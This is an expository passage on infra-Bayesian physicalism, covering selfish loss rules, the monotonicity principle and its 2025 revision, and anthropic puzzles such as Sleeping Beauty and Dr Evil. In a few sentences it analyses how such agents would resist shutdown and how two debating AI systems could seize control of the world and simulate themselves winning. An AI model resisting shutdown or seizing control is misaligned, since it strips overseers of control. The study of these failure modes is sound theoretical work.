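A selfish agent then needs a rule for combining their fates. Let X be the set of histories, each ending with the agent's latest action, that the agent experiences somewhere in the world. Let L(d) be the loss of a complete history d, one that lasts until the time horizon. Kosoy and Appel define the selfish loss as

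min over h in X of [max over complete histories d that extend h of L(d)].

The selfish loss is the loss of the best-off copy, so adding a copy can never increase it. If a copy's life ends early, its loss is calculated as if the worst possible continuation had followed. Suppose the horizon is ten steps and the loss is the share of steps without a reward. One copy lives through all ten steps and is rewarded in six, for a loss of 0.4. Another is rewarded in each of its first five steps and then ceases to exist. Its five missing steps count as unrewarded, so its loss is 0.5, and the selfish loss is 0.4. If the second copy had lasted for seven rewarded steps, the selfish loss would have been 0.3.

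This rule can make an agent callous towards its other copies. Suppose the copy in the red room faces a loss of 0.3 and the one in the green room faces 0.8. The red-room copy could lower the other's loss to 0.4 by raising its own to 0.31. The selfish physicalist agent would refuse. An agent that cared about the average over its copies, as in Kosoy's model of robots, would accept, because the average falls from 0.55 to 0.355.

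The rule also gives a surprising answer for the two brains. Suppose both must choose the same action, A or B, before either can tell which brain it is. To use made-up numbers, A gives the heavy brain a loss of 0.2 and the triplicate brain a loss of 0.9, while B gives the heavy brain 0.6 and the triplicate brain 0.3.

| How the agent combines the two brains | Loss with A | Loss with B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
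| Count instances (heavy brain 1/4) | 0.725 | 0.375 | B |
| Weigh by mass (heavy brain 2/3) | 0.433 | 0.5 | A |
| Count each pattern once (heavy brain 1/2) | 0.55 | 0.45 | B |
| Assume one is the worse-off brain | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| Physicalist selfish loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | A |

If both brains exist, the selfish loss depends on the one that does better. The reader who sided with Kosoy thought that infra-Bayesianism would recommend acting as the brain with the lower expected utility, which would be right if the hypothesis left open which of the two brains existed. Kosoy and Appel call their formula for the loss "somewhat arbitrary", and it is harder to defend than their refusal to count identical copies, because an agent can reasonably ignore how many machines have the same experience and still care what happens to a copy with a different experience.

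### Worlds with no copies and worlds with too many

A physicalist agent doesn't assume that it exists. A hypothesis can predict no copies of the agent, one copy or many. As with ordinary laws, a hypothesis affects the agent's choice only if the loss under that hypothesis depends on the agent's policy.

Suppose the agent gives weight 0.5 to a world that never runs it, 0.3 to a world that runs it on one history, and 0.2 to a world that runs it on every possible sequence of observations. Whatever the policy, the loss is 1 in the first world and 0 in the third, where some copy always sees the best possible observations. If two policies have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in the second world, their weighted totals are 0.56 and 0.68. The difference comes entirely from the second world, even though its weight is only 0.3.

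In effect, the agent acts as if it lives in a world that contains it but does not contain every version of it. If everything else is equal, a hypothesis that makes the agent's existence nine times as likely also has nine times as much influence on its policy. This is how a theory of origins, such as evolution, can gain credit for explaining why the agent exists. A world with a trillion identical copies gets no further advantage over a world with one. (One can construct loss functions for which worlds with every version still matter, for instance if the loss depends only on actions.)

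Bostrom has another argument for counting copies, which concerns a universe where every possible experience occurs somewhere. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K, nearly everyone who measures it reads 2.7 K, and only a few deluded observers read 3.1 K. But if each experience counts once, however many observers have it, the two readings are equally common, so neither is evidence of the temperature.

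A selfish physicalist agent would sensibly treat its measurement as evidence here, but only because of hypotheses that may be false. An infinite universe runs the agent's program on both readings whatever the temperature is, so its policy makes little difference there. Its choices therefore depend on hypotheses about smaller worlds, in which a reading of 2.7 K is good evidence about the temperature. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely given the cosmological data, those hypotheses are false.

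### Memories of things that never happened

Someone could run G on a made-up history, creating a copy with false memories. In updateless decision theory, choosing a policy fixes the agent's action on every input, including made-up histories. An agent that plans for such cases can't rely on its memory, so it can't be sure it has learned anything.

Kosoy and Appel therefore restrict which actions the agent takes responsibility for. Choosing the policy π fixes the action on a history h only if the world also runs G on every earlier stage of h and each action remembered in h is the one G takes at that stage. If the agent also uses a computer for experiments, h must contain only correct results from it. If a history fails any of these tests, the agent treats its copy's action there as an event outside its control.

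To evaluate π, the agent keeps only the contributions in Br(Θ) that are consistent with π in this restricted sense and takes the highest expected loss among them. It chooses the policy that minimizes this value.

For example, suppose a simulator runs G on "saw a red room, raised the left hand, saw a green room". The agent takes no responsibility for what this copy does next if the world never runs G on "saw a red room", or if G would have raised its right hand after seeing the red room. But if the simulator starts from the beginning and lets G choose each action, the copy's history is as real as any other.

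Sleep and anaesthesia don't break the chain, because the sequence of actions and observations continues where it stopped. The condition only requires that the world run each stage somewhere, so the stages can happen on different machines, even far apart.

This restriction is why the physicalist agent may take both boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem with buttons A and B, since a simulation that remembers pressing the other button has a false memory.

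Kosoy and Appel call the condition tentative. They have proved that only the policy's actions on histories it could produce matter. Kosoy also expects that if an experiment could reveal which hypothesis is true at almost no loss to the agent, the agent will do almost as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel have not yet proved any bound of this kind.

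## Must such an agent welcome more copies of itself?

A selfish physicalist agent's loss is the loss of its best-off copy, so gaining a copy can't increase it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) allows other loss formulas, but they must all satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's loss can never rise because the world runs more programs. No allowed formula can therefore make an agent avoid extra copies as such. On AXRP, Kosoy called the monotonicity principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

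### Why the agent can't wish a program away

The principle comes from the bridge transform. In the lamp example, the probability that the program does not run was at most 0.4, and could be lower because the transform never rules out that a program runs.

This follows from the definition. Suppose we take a contribution in the transformed belief and replace α in some of its triples (y, α, x) with a smaller set that still contains y, so that physics determines more facts about computations. To test the new contribution, we change y in every possible way and delete the triples where the changed y falls outside α. A smaller α can only mean more deletions, so the remaining weights are no higher than before. The original hypothesis Θ contains every contribution whose weights are no higher than those of one of its members, so the new contribution passes the test too.

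Kosoy explains informally that any description of the world might leave something out. For example, something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people. Kosoy and Appel wanted a finer description to narrow the agent's beliefs without contradicting them, so a coarse description must never rule out a program.

Under the worst-case rule, this makes any wish that a program not run idle. Suppose the agent can install either the earlier lamp, which responds to the program's output, or a lamp that shows green 90% of the time whatever the output is. (The choice of lamps is not Kosoy and Appel's example.)

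| The agent's loss | Responsive lamp, worst case | Unresponsive lamp, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if the program does not run | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 if the program runs | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run installs the responsive lamp, but an agent that wants it not to run has no reason to prefer either lamp, because Murphy can always suppose that the program is running somewhere the agent can't see.

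Kosoy and Appel proved the general version. Whatever loss function L we give the agent, it acts as if its loss were

L̃(y, α) = max over α′ ⊆ α with y in α′ of L(y, α′),

and L̃ never rises when physics settles more facts. For example, let the loss start at 0.5, fall by 0.3 if a happy person's program runs, and rise by 0.2 if a miserable person's program runs. Murphy always supposes that the miserable program runs, so the agent's loss is 0.4 if the happy program certainly runs and 0.7 if it certainly doesn't. The agent would make the miserable program run for the sake of any increase in the happy program's chances.

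The principle still allows an agent to prefer some programs to others. Kosoy considers an agent that can experience only a red room or a green room. Its loss must be highest if it experiences neither and lowest if it experiences both, but it may prefer either room to the other.

### Ice cream and torture

A critic of the theory imagines an infra-Bayesian agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. Murphy supposes that countless copies of this torture are already going on inside quarks, so one more makes hardly any difference. Murphy does not suppose that quarks are full of children enjoying ice cream, because that would be good, so the ice cream still counts and the agent creates the victim.

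The argument works only if each further copy of an experience matters less than the one before. If the badness of n identical tortures grows like √n, the first adds 1, but one more after a million adds only 0.0005. The critic finds this assumption plausible and argues that it leads to the same result in infra-Bayesianism without physicalism. If the badness grew in proportion to n, each torture would add as much as the first, and the agent might refuse. Physicalism can't express that preference because α does not record how many times the world runs a program.

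Kosoy answered that the result also requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to let anything be simulated somewhere. Physicalist agents have this uncertainty because it makes coarse and fine descriptions fit together, which she conjectures is important for learning, though nobody has shown that learning requires it. An infra-Bayesian agent without this uncertainty can avoid the conclusion, so the objection is much stronger against physicalism than against the theory as a whole.

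### Death and extra copies

For a selfish agent, the principle makes no outcome worse than ceasing to exist. Suppose the loss is again the share of ten steps without a reward, and the agent has received nothing in the first five. If it ceases to exist, its loss is 1. If it continues, its loss is 0.9 with a single reward and 1 with none, so it never prefers ceasing to exist. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

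The death of one copy is a different matter. If one copy receives a reward in six of its ten steps and another in only one, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and the selfish loss is

min(0.4, 0.9) = 0.4.

The loss would also be 0.4 if the second copy died early or had never existed. The agent is therefore indifferent to creating a badly off copy, and would create one if that gave the first copy one extra reward.

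If the new copy's fate is uncertain, the agent wants to create it. Suppose the new copy has a 20% chance of a loss of 0.1 and otherwise has a loss of 0.9. The expected selfish loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. With ten such copies whose outcomes are independent, it falls to about 0.13, although on average eight of the ten end up with a loss of 0.9. The selfish physicalist agent gains by making copies before their outcomes are determined, unlike Kosoy's robots, which raised their average by copying themselves after good luck.

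The surest way to minimize the selfish loss is to run a simulation of the agent's program from the beginning and reward it at every step. That copy has a loss of 0, so the selfish loss is 0 whatever happens to the original. Kosoy has drawn a similar conclusion about debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to win a human judge's approval. Two physicalist systems could both succeed by seizing control of the world and then running each debater's program with input indicating that it had won. Their interests can't be exactly opposed, because if L and −L both obey the monotonicity principle, neither loss depends on which programs run.

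For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and an additional world with no causal connection to ours can never be bad on balance. Kosoy and Appel argue that this might do little harm in practice. An AI that had learned a person's values in this distorted form would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible. They see little incentive for this in most cases, but note that an AI seeking a compromise between Alice and Bob might build each of them a separate world, and Alice's might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

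The critic's ice cream example suggests that such incentives are more common than that, because a small benefit that comes with suffering is enough to create one, even if the agent does not want the suffering itself.

### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel call the principle odd because people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. They list four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

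The principle may be right for perfect physicalists, but humans are not. Evolution had no need to make us physicalists, and people took centuries to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human preferences might therefore have to supplement each physical hypothesis with a "theory of epiphenomena" that would predict, for example, which of several copies "I" will experience being. This would allow for a person's fear of becoming the badly off copy. But it would also bring back the question of self-location that physicalism had set aside, and the added theory looks much like a bridge rule.

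Alternatively, the formalism may be flawed. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple repair, keeping only the contributions in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits. They reject it because finer descriptions could then contradict coarser ones, which they expect to interfere with learning.

The third response is that no agent can be certain what death is like, because it has never died before. Suppose continuing to live means a loss of 0.95, and the agent gives a 10% probability to an afterlife with a loss of 0.3. Dying then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so the agent prefers to die. On this account, a person who would rather die than suffer has a prior that is biased against believing in death. That seems a poor description of someone who wants to die because they are convinced that death is the end.

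Finally, one can accept the consequences and say that we *should* have such preferences. In partial support, one reader suggested that evolution gave us an intense aversion to certain kinds of suffering because they threatened our ancestors' survival. The wish not to exist would then be a side effect of that aversion, and on reflection we might give up the wish. Even if this explains where the wish came from, it doesn't show that the wish is mistaken.

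About a year later, Kosoy reviewed her work with Appel and called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. She wrote that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but that physicalism was still her best guess at how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

### A version without the principle

Kosoy has since found a way to remove the principle, in a version of the theory published in April 2025. It changes the default, so that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The new bridge transform has three steps:

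1. Apply the original transform.
2. Keep only the contributions in which physics settles as few computational facts as possible.
3. Add every contribution that results from changing outputs within α and deleting what falls outside it, then add all mixtures, limits and contributions with lower weights.

The second step is the simple repair from 2021. The third ensures that a hypothesis can't specify a program's output with certainty unless the world runs that program. In Kosoy's rough summary, two further constraints follow. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs either all run or none do.

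With the responsive lamp, the probability that the program does not run is now exactly 0.4, rather than anything up to 0.4 as before. An agent that wants the program not to run therefore has an expected loss of 0.6 with that lamp and 0 with the unresponsive one, so its preference now affects its choice, and it installs the unresponsive lamp. The agent can also prefer ceasing to exist to a miserable life, if its loss function ranks them that way.

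A drawback of the new transform is that learning more can overturn a conclusion the agent was certain of. Suppose a hypothesis has only one possible physical state and leaves a program's output, 0 or 1, completely open. Nothing physical depends on the output, so the transform implies that the world certainly does not run the program. A second hypothesis has the same physical state but fixes the output at 1, and the transform then implies that the world certainly does run the program. An agent that wants the program not to run has a loss of 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, although the second only adds information to the first. The original transform avoids this reversal because it allows, even under the first hypothesis, that the program may be running.

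This is a serious drawback for a theory whose main attraction is its guarantees, since a bound on loss can now hold under a vague hypothesis but fail under a more precise version of it. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which limits the guarantees possible for an agent that wants a program not to run. When the new version appeared, physicalism still had no definition of regret, let alone a bound on it, so it was an open question whether the new transform makes learning harder.

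The change also gives selfish agents more ways to combine their copies' outcomes. The table compares four rules for the two copies, one of which receives six rewards in ten steps while the other receives one. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Selfish loss | First copy alone | Both copies | Obeys the monotonicity principle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the best-off copy | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
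| 1 − (total rewards)/20 | 0.7 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Average loss over different histories | 0.4 | 0.65 | No |
| Loss of the worst-off copy | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |

The original theory permitted the second rule, so it never forced an agent to care only about its best-off copy. Kosoy has said taking the minimum seemed less extreme than taking a sum. The new version also permits the last two rules, under which the agent would refuse to create the badly-off copy.

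Under all four rules, only copies with different histories count separately. If an operator runs the badly-off copy on three machines with identical inputs, the average loss stays at 0.65. Counting each machine separately would raise the average to 0.775, but the new version keeps α, so it still can't do this.

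## What would the agent bet in Sleeping Beauty?

Sleeping Beauty is a puzzle about one person whose awakenings may have identical inputs, so it shows the consequences of counting them once, twice or not at all. On Sunday, experimenters explain the procedure to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

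### One half or one third

"Halfers" answer 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking.

"Thirders" answer 1/3. The philosopher Adam Elga, who made the puzzle famous in 2000, argued for this in two steps. If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so the two days are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday evening. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are therefore equally likely.

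Each answer follows from a general rule for counting observers. In Armstrong's wording, the self-sampling assumption keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats you as a random pick from the observers in that world, so heads stays at 1/2 and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each. The self-indication assumption treats you as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, so each of the three awakenings gets 1/3.

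Both rules have problems. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and conditions in the usual way raises the probability of heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" stay at 1/2 but have to change the rule for conditioning. Self-indication favours theories with more observers, which seems to make a thirder certain that the universe is infinite before looking at it.

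Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, proved that these costs are unavoidable. Beauty might want to be indifferent between her possible locations, to agree with an outsider who telephones her cell and shares all the same information, and to keep the coin's ordinary odds. Together with a mild technical condition, no probability measure meets all three demands unless the number of observers, if there are any, is fixed in advance. Without the third demand, only the thirder's measure is left (under a condition that ordinary cases meet). It gives an event F the probability

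E[X·1_F] / E[X],

where X is the number of observers and 1_F is 1 if F happens and 0 otherwise. For heads, that is (1/2 × 1)/(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because the coin lands heads in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings.

### Setting the price on Sunday

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the question by choosing its policy before the experiment. There seems to be no published infra-Bayesian solution to Sleeping Beauty, so the infra-Bayesian derivations below are this report's own.

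Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Because Beauty can forget, the case needs Kosoy's sketch with memory states. Her memories are the same at every awakening, so she buys every time or never. If every purchase counts, buying is worth

½(1 − x) + ½(−2x) = ½ − (3/2)x,

and she should buy below 1/3. If only one purchase counts, for instance because the experimenters cancel Tuesday's, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should buy below 1/2.

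Beauty knows that the coin is fair, so her belief is a single distribution and Murphy has no influence. Updating on waking up doesn't change her ranking of the policies, because she wakes whichever way the coin lands. An agent can pay up to 1/3 for a bet on heads without concluding that heads has a probability of 1/3.

The highest price an ordinary agent will pay also does not show what she believes. A halfer who treats both tails purchases as one decision buys when ½(1 − x) exceeds ½ × 2x, that is, when x is below 1/3. A thirder who considers only the ticket on offer buys when ⅓(1 − x) exceeds ⅔x, which gives the same limit. But a thirder who also treats the two purchases as one decision buys only below 1/5, because she counts the second awakening twice. At a price of 0.25 she refuses to buy, although buying at every awakening would gain her 0.125 on average, as judged on Sunday.

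### Whose winnings count?

Armstrong builds his anthropic decision theory on this observation. The theory uses only the ordinary probability of each world, the agent's preferences and the fact that identical copies decide alike. His ticket pays on tails, so the table gives the mirror image of his results. The last two rows cover a version where the experimenters create one person on heads and two on tails.

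| What the agent cares about | Result on heads | Result on tails | Buys below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cause that receives all the winnings | 1 − x | −2x | 1/3 |
| Total welfare of the copies | 1 − x | −2x | 1/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1 − x | −x | 1/2 |
| Itself, or whichever copy exists on heads | 1 − x | −x | 1/2 |
| Only the person in this body | (1 − x)/2 on average | −x | 1/3 |

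If the coin lands heads, the agent in the last row has only a 50% chance of being the person the experimenters create, and it doesn't care about a world where somebody else exists instead.

If an agent averages welfare over other people too, the price depends on how many it includes. With Ω others, the limit is (2 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 with no others, about 0.35 with ten and close to 1/3 with a large crowd. Armstrong compares this to a known weakness of self-sampling, whose answers depend on which observers one counts.

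Armstrong's theory and the infra-Bayesian one agree whenever they count the same winnings. He assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self forgets the commitment or wants something else. He needs further principles for selfish agents, whose copies want different things. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan because of its update rule, but that rule doesn't specify whose winnings belong in the utility function.

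### One simulated run or many

Kosoy's robot model suits the version with copies because the model picks a robot from those that exist at one moment, and in the original version Beauty's awakenings happen at different times. One robot remains one if the coin lands heads and becomes two if it lands tails, and each robot decides whether to buy before it learns the result.

Her hypothesis simulates the process once and picks a robot from the resulting population. In half of the simulated runs, the coin lands heads for every robot, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below 1/2. One can instead pool the expected numbers of robots over all possible runs. These are 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails, so the share of heads is 1/3. Kosoy's claim about frames of reference covers only weightings within a population, whereas pooling also gives larger populations more weight.

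The two methods' answers converge as the number of robots tossing their own coins grows. Pooling always gives 1/3. The average share of heads within a run is 1/2 with one robot at the start, 5/12 (about 0.42) with two, about 0.349 with ten, and about 0.335 with a hundred. With many independent coins, the size of the population hardly varies from run to run, so weighting runs by size makes little difference. Barlow reaches the same conclusion for a cosmological model with many observers and many independent parts. A large population alone isn't enough. If a hundred robots all depend on one coin, there will be either 100 or 200 of them, and the average share stays at 1/2.

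The two methods lead to opposite choices in a single experiment. At a price of 0.4, buying raises the copies' expected average winnings by 0.1 but lowers their expected total winnings by 0.1. Repeating the experiment does not make the two figures converge, because each is already an exact expectation for a different goal.

### One computation, two awakenings

For a physicalist agent, the Monday and Tuesday awakenings have the same history: memories of Sunday, then waking up. The world therefore runs only one computation on tails. (Tuesday's history contains no false memories in the theory's sense, because the program did run at each remembered stage.) Suppose a bet costs x and pays 1 on heads. The agent is selfish and learns the result before each awakening ends, but never learns which day it is. It ends up with 1 − x on heads and −x on tails, so it buys the bet when x is below 1/2, as a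 halfer would.

This price depends on the loss function and on what happens after the bet. Suppose Beauty learns which day it is after she decides. On tails, the world now runs two histories that differ at the end. To allow for a loss based on total reward, let her receive 1 at each awakening before she buys anything, so that no history has a negative reward.

| What lowers the agent's loss | Buys below, day never revealed | Buys below, day revealed after the bet |
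| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of the best-off copy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total reward over different histories | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average reward over different histories | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Number of different happy lives that one bank account can fund | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only the 2025 version of physicalism, introduced in *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, allows the third rule. Under the second rule, a note that Beauty reads after betting changes what she should pay, although it changes neither the coin nor the money. This strange result follows directly from counting different histories but not identical ones.

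The last rule describes an unselfish agent. It values money only for the lives that money can pay for, because Kosoy and Appel attach value only to computations. Physicalism counts a decision once if a single computation makes it, but it can still count each of the decision's effects, and two withdrawals leave less in the account than one. If the number of lives is proportional to the money, the agent therefore loses twice as much on tails and buys only at prices below 1/3.

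The selfish price also changes if Beauty might not wake at all, because a hypothesis matters only as far as the agent can influence the loss under it. In the standard experiment, the agent has the same influence on heads as on tails, since it certainly wakes in both cases. Now suppose that each planned awakening fails independently with probability f. The program runs with probability 1 − f on heads and 1 − f² on tails. If an agent that never wakes has the same loss whatever its policy was, buying is worthwhile when

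(1 − f)(1 − x) > (1 − f²)x, or x < 1/(2 + f).

The limit is 1/2 if the awakenings never fail and 0.4 if half of them fail, and it approaches 1/3 as failure becomes nearly certain. When each awakening is very likely to fail, two awakenings are almost twice as likely as one to run the program at least once, so the agent bets almost like a thirder without counting copies.

### Refusing both sides of the bet

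Someone who can't choose between 1/3 and 1/2 as the probability of heads might use a credal set containing every probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose the agent considers only the ticket in front of it, which pays 1 on heads and is priced at x. In the worst case, buying the ticket is worth 1/3 − x and selling it is worth x − 1/2. The agent therefore buys when x is below 1/3, sells when x is above 1/2, and does neither in between.

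At 0.4, this caution is never the best choice, because selling raises the expected total by 0.1 and buying raises the expected average by 0.1. A prior with weight 1/2 on each answer would lead the agent to buy below 5/12 and sell above it. But neither the set nor this prior comes from updating on the experiment, since Beauty knows the coin is fair and waking rules nothing out. Both represent doubt about how to count, which further evidence about the coin would not reduce. If the designer can specify whose winnings matter, using the set only makes the agent miss out on expected profit.

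A set that leaves only the day open arguably represents ignorance better. Let q be the probability that it is Monday if the coin landed tails. If Beauty keeps Elga's other premise, that heads and tails are equally likely on a Monday, then the probability of heads is q/(1 + q), which ranges from 0 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1. In the worst case, a ticket on heads is worth nothing to her and a ticket on tails is worth 1/2. If she instead keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout, as halfers do, q does not affect either price.

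### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga defended indifference between one's possible locations with another story. Dr Evil is about to attack the Earth when he receives a credible message saying that somebody has created a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should assign probability 1/2 to being the duplicate, and so has good reason to surrender.

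Brian Weatherson replied in 2005 that indifference principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no reason to favour either possibility is different from knowing that the odds are even, so an agent might reasonably hold a set of probabilities instead of assigning 1/2 to each. Infra-Bayesians make the same distinction when they refuse to average over a credal set.

To see what this changes, suppose Dr Evil has three options, with the following made-up utilities.

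| Action | If he is the original | If he is the duplicate | Average | Lower | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Surrender | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that follows Elga surrenders, because surrendering has the highest average payoff. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about which copy it is stalls, because stalling guarantees 0.5. A selfish physicalist agent whose loss is that of its best-off copy attacks, because both copies exist, their histories will soon differ, and the threat affects only the copy that does worse.

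The earlier suggestion about the two brains was that an agent with this complete uncertainty should act as the copy with the worst prospects. That is right only if the same copy does worse whatever the agent chooses. Here the duplicate does worse if they attack or stall, but the original does worse if they surrender. Acting only for the duplicate would mean surrendering, and acting only for the original would mean attacking. Under the worst-case rule, the agent stalls, which isn't the best option for either copy. Beauty's worst case also depends on her choice, since it is Tuesday for the ticket on heads and Monday for the ticket on tails.

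Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that there is a correct self-locating credence for an agent to be ignorant of. If Dr Evil knows everything about the world except which of two copies he is, no physical process put "him" into one body or the other, so his credence has no such process to track. An agent with a fixed goal ordinarily needs evidence to find the best betting odds, but here the goal alone determines them. If the agent gives weight cᵢ to the winnings of copy i, it will bet as if its probability of being copy i were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.

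In Adlam's example, experimenters label five copies of a person 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed them in proportion to their labels for a year. The copies wake without knowing their size and bet on their own label. If they want as many winners as possible, they all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and the largest is more than twice as heavy as each copy labelled 1, they all bet on 10. Neither group is mistaken about the facts. Adlam leaves Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about one's place in it, but suggests in a footnote that the double halfers are right.

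If Adlam is right, a credal set over Dr Evil's location leaves open how much each copy matters, and the worst-case rule gives priority to whichever copy is worse off. One can defend that as fairness between copies. The usual argument for the rule is that it protects an agent from facts it can't know. But that argument gives the rule little support here, because Dr Evil already knows that both copies exist and what will happen to each.

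Rejecting indifference has costs of its own. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft, start from Boltzmann brains, which chance assembles for a moment with random experiences. If a well-supported cosmology implies that most observers with your evidence are such brains, indifference forces you either to reject the cosmology or to believe that you are hallucinating. They therefore consider giving deceived observers less weight. (Two of them had earlier argued that indifference has absurd consequences. They now accept, after replies by other philosophers, that those arguments add nothing beyond this sceptical problem.)

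In one test case, someone sees a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then a fair coin is tossed. On tails, a new person sees a green room on Tuesday. On heads, the new person sees a white room that looks green because of green light. Suppose that this deceived observer gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world, that the two observers on tails get equal weight, and that heads and tails are equally likely given that it is Monday. The overall probability of heads is then 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35, although the coin is fair. If the deceived observer gets zero weight, the case becomes Sleeping Beauty and the probability of heads is 1/3.

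An agent that chooses a policy in advance can discount the deceived observer without this puzzle. It keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and counts the deceived observer's winnings at a tenth of their value. If everyone may buy a ticket on heads at price x, buying is worthwhile when 1.1(1 − x) exceeds 2x, so the highest worthwhile price is again about 0.35.
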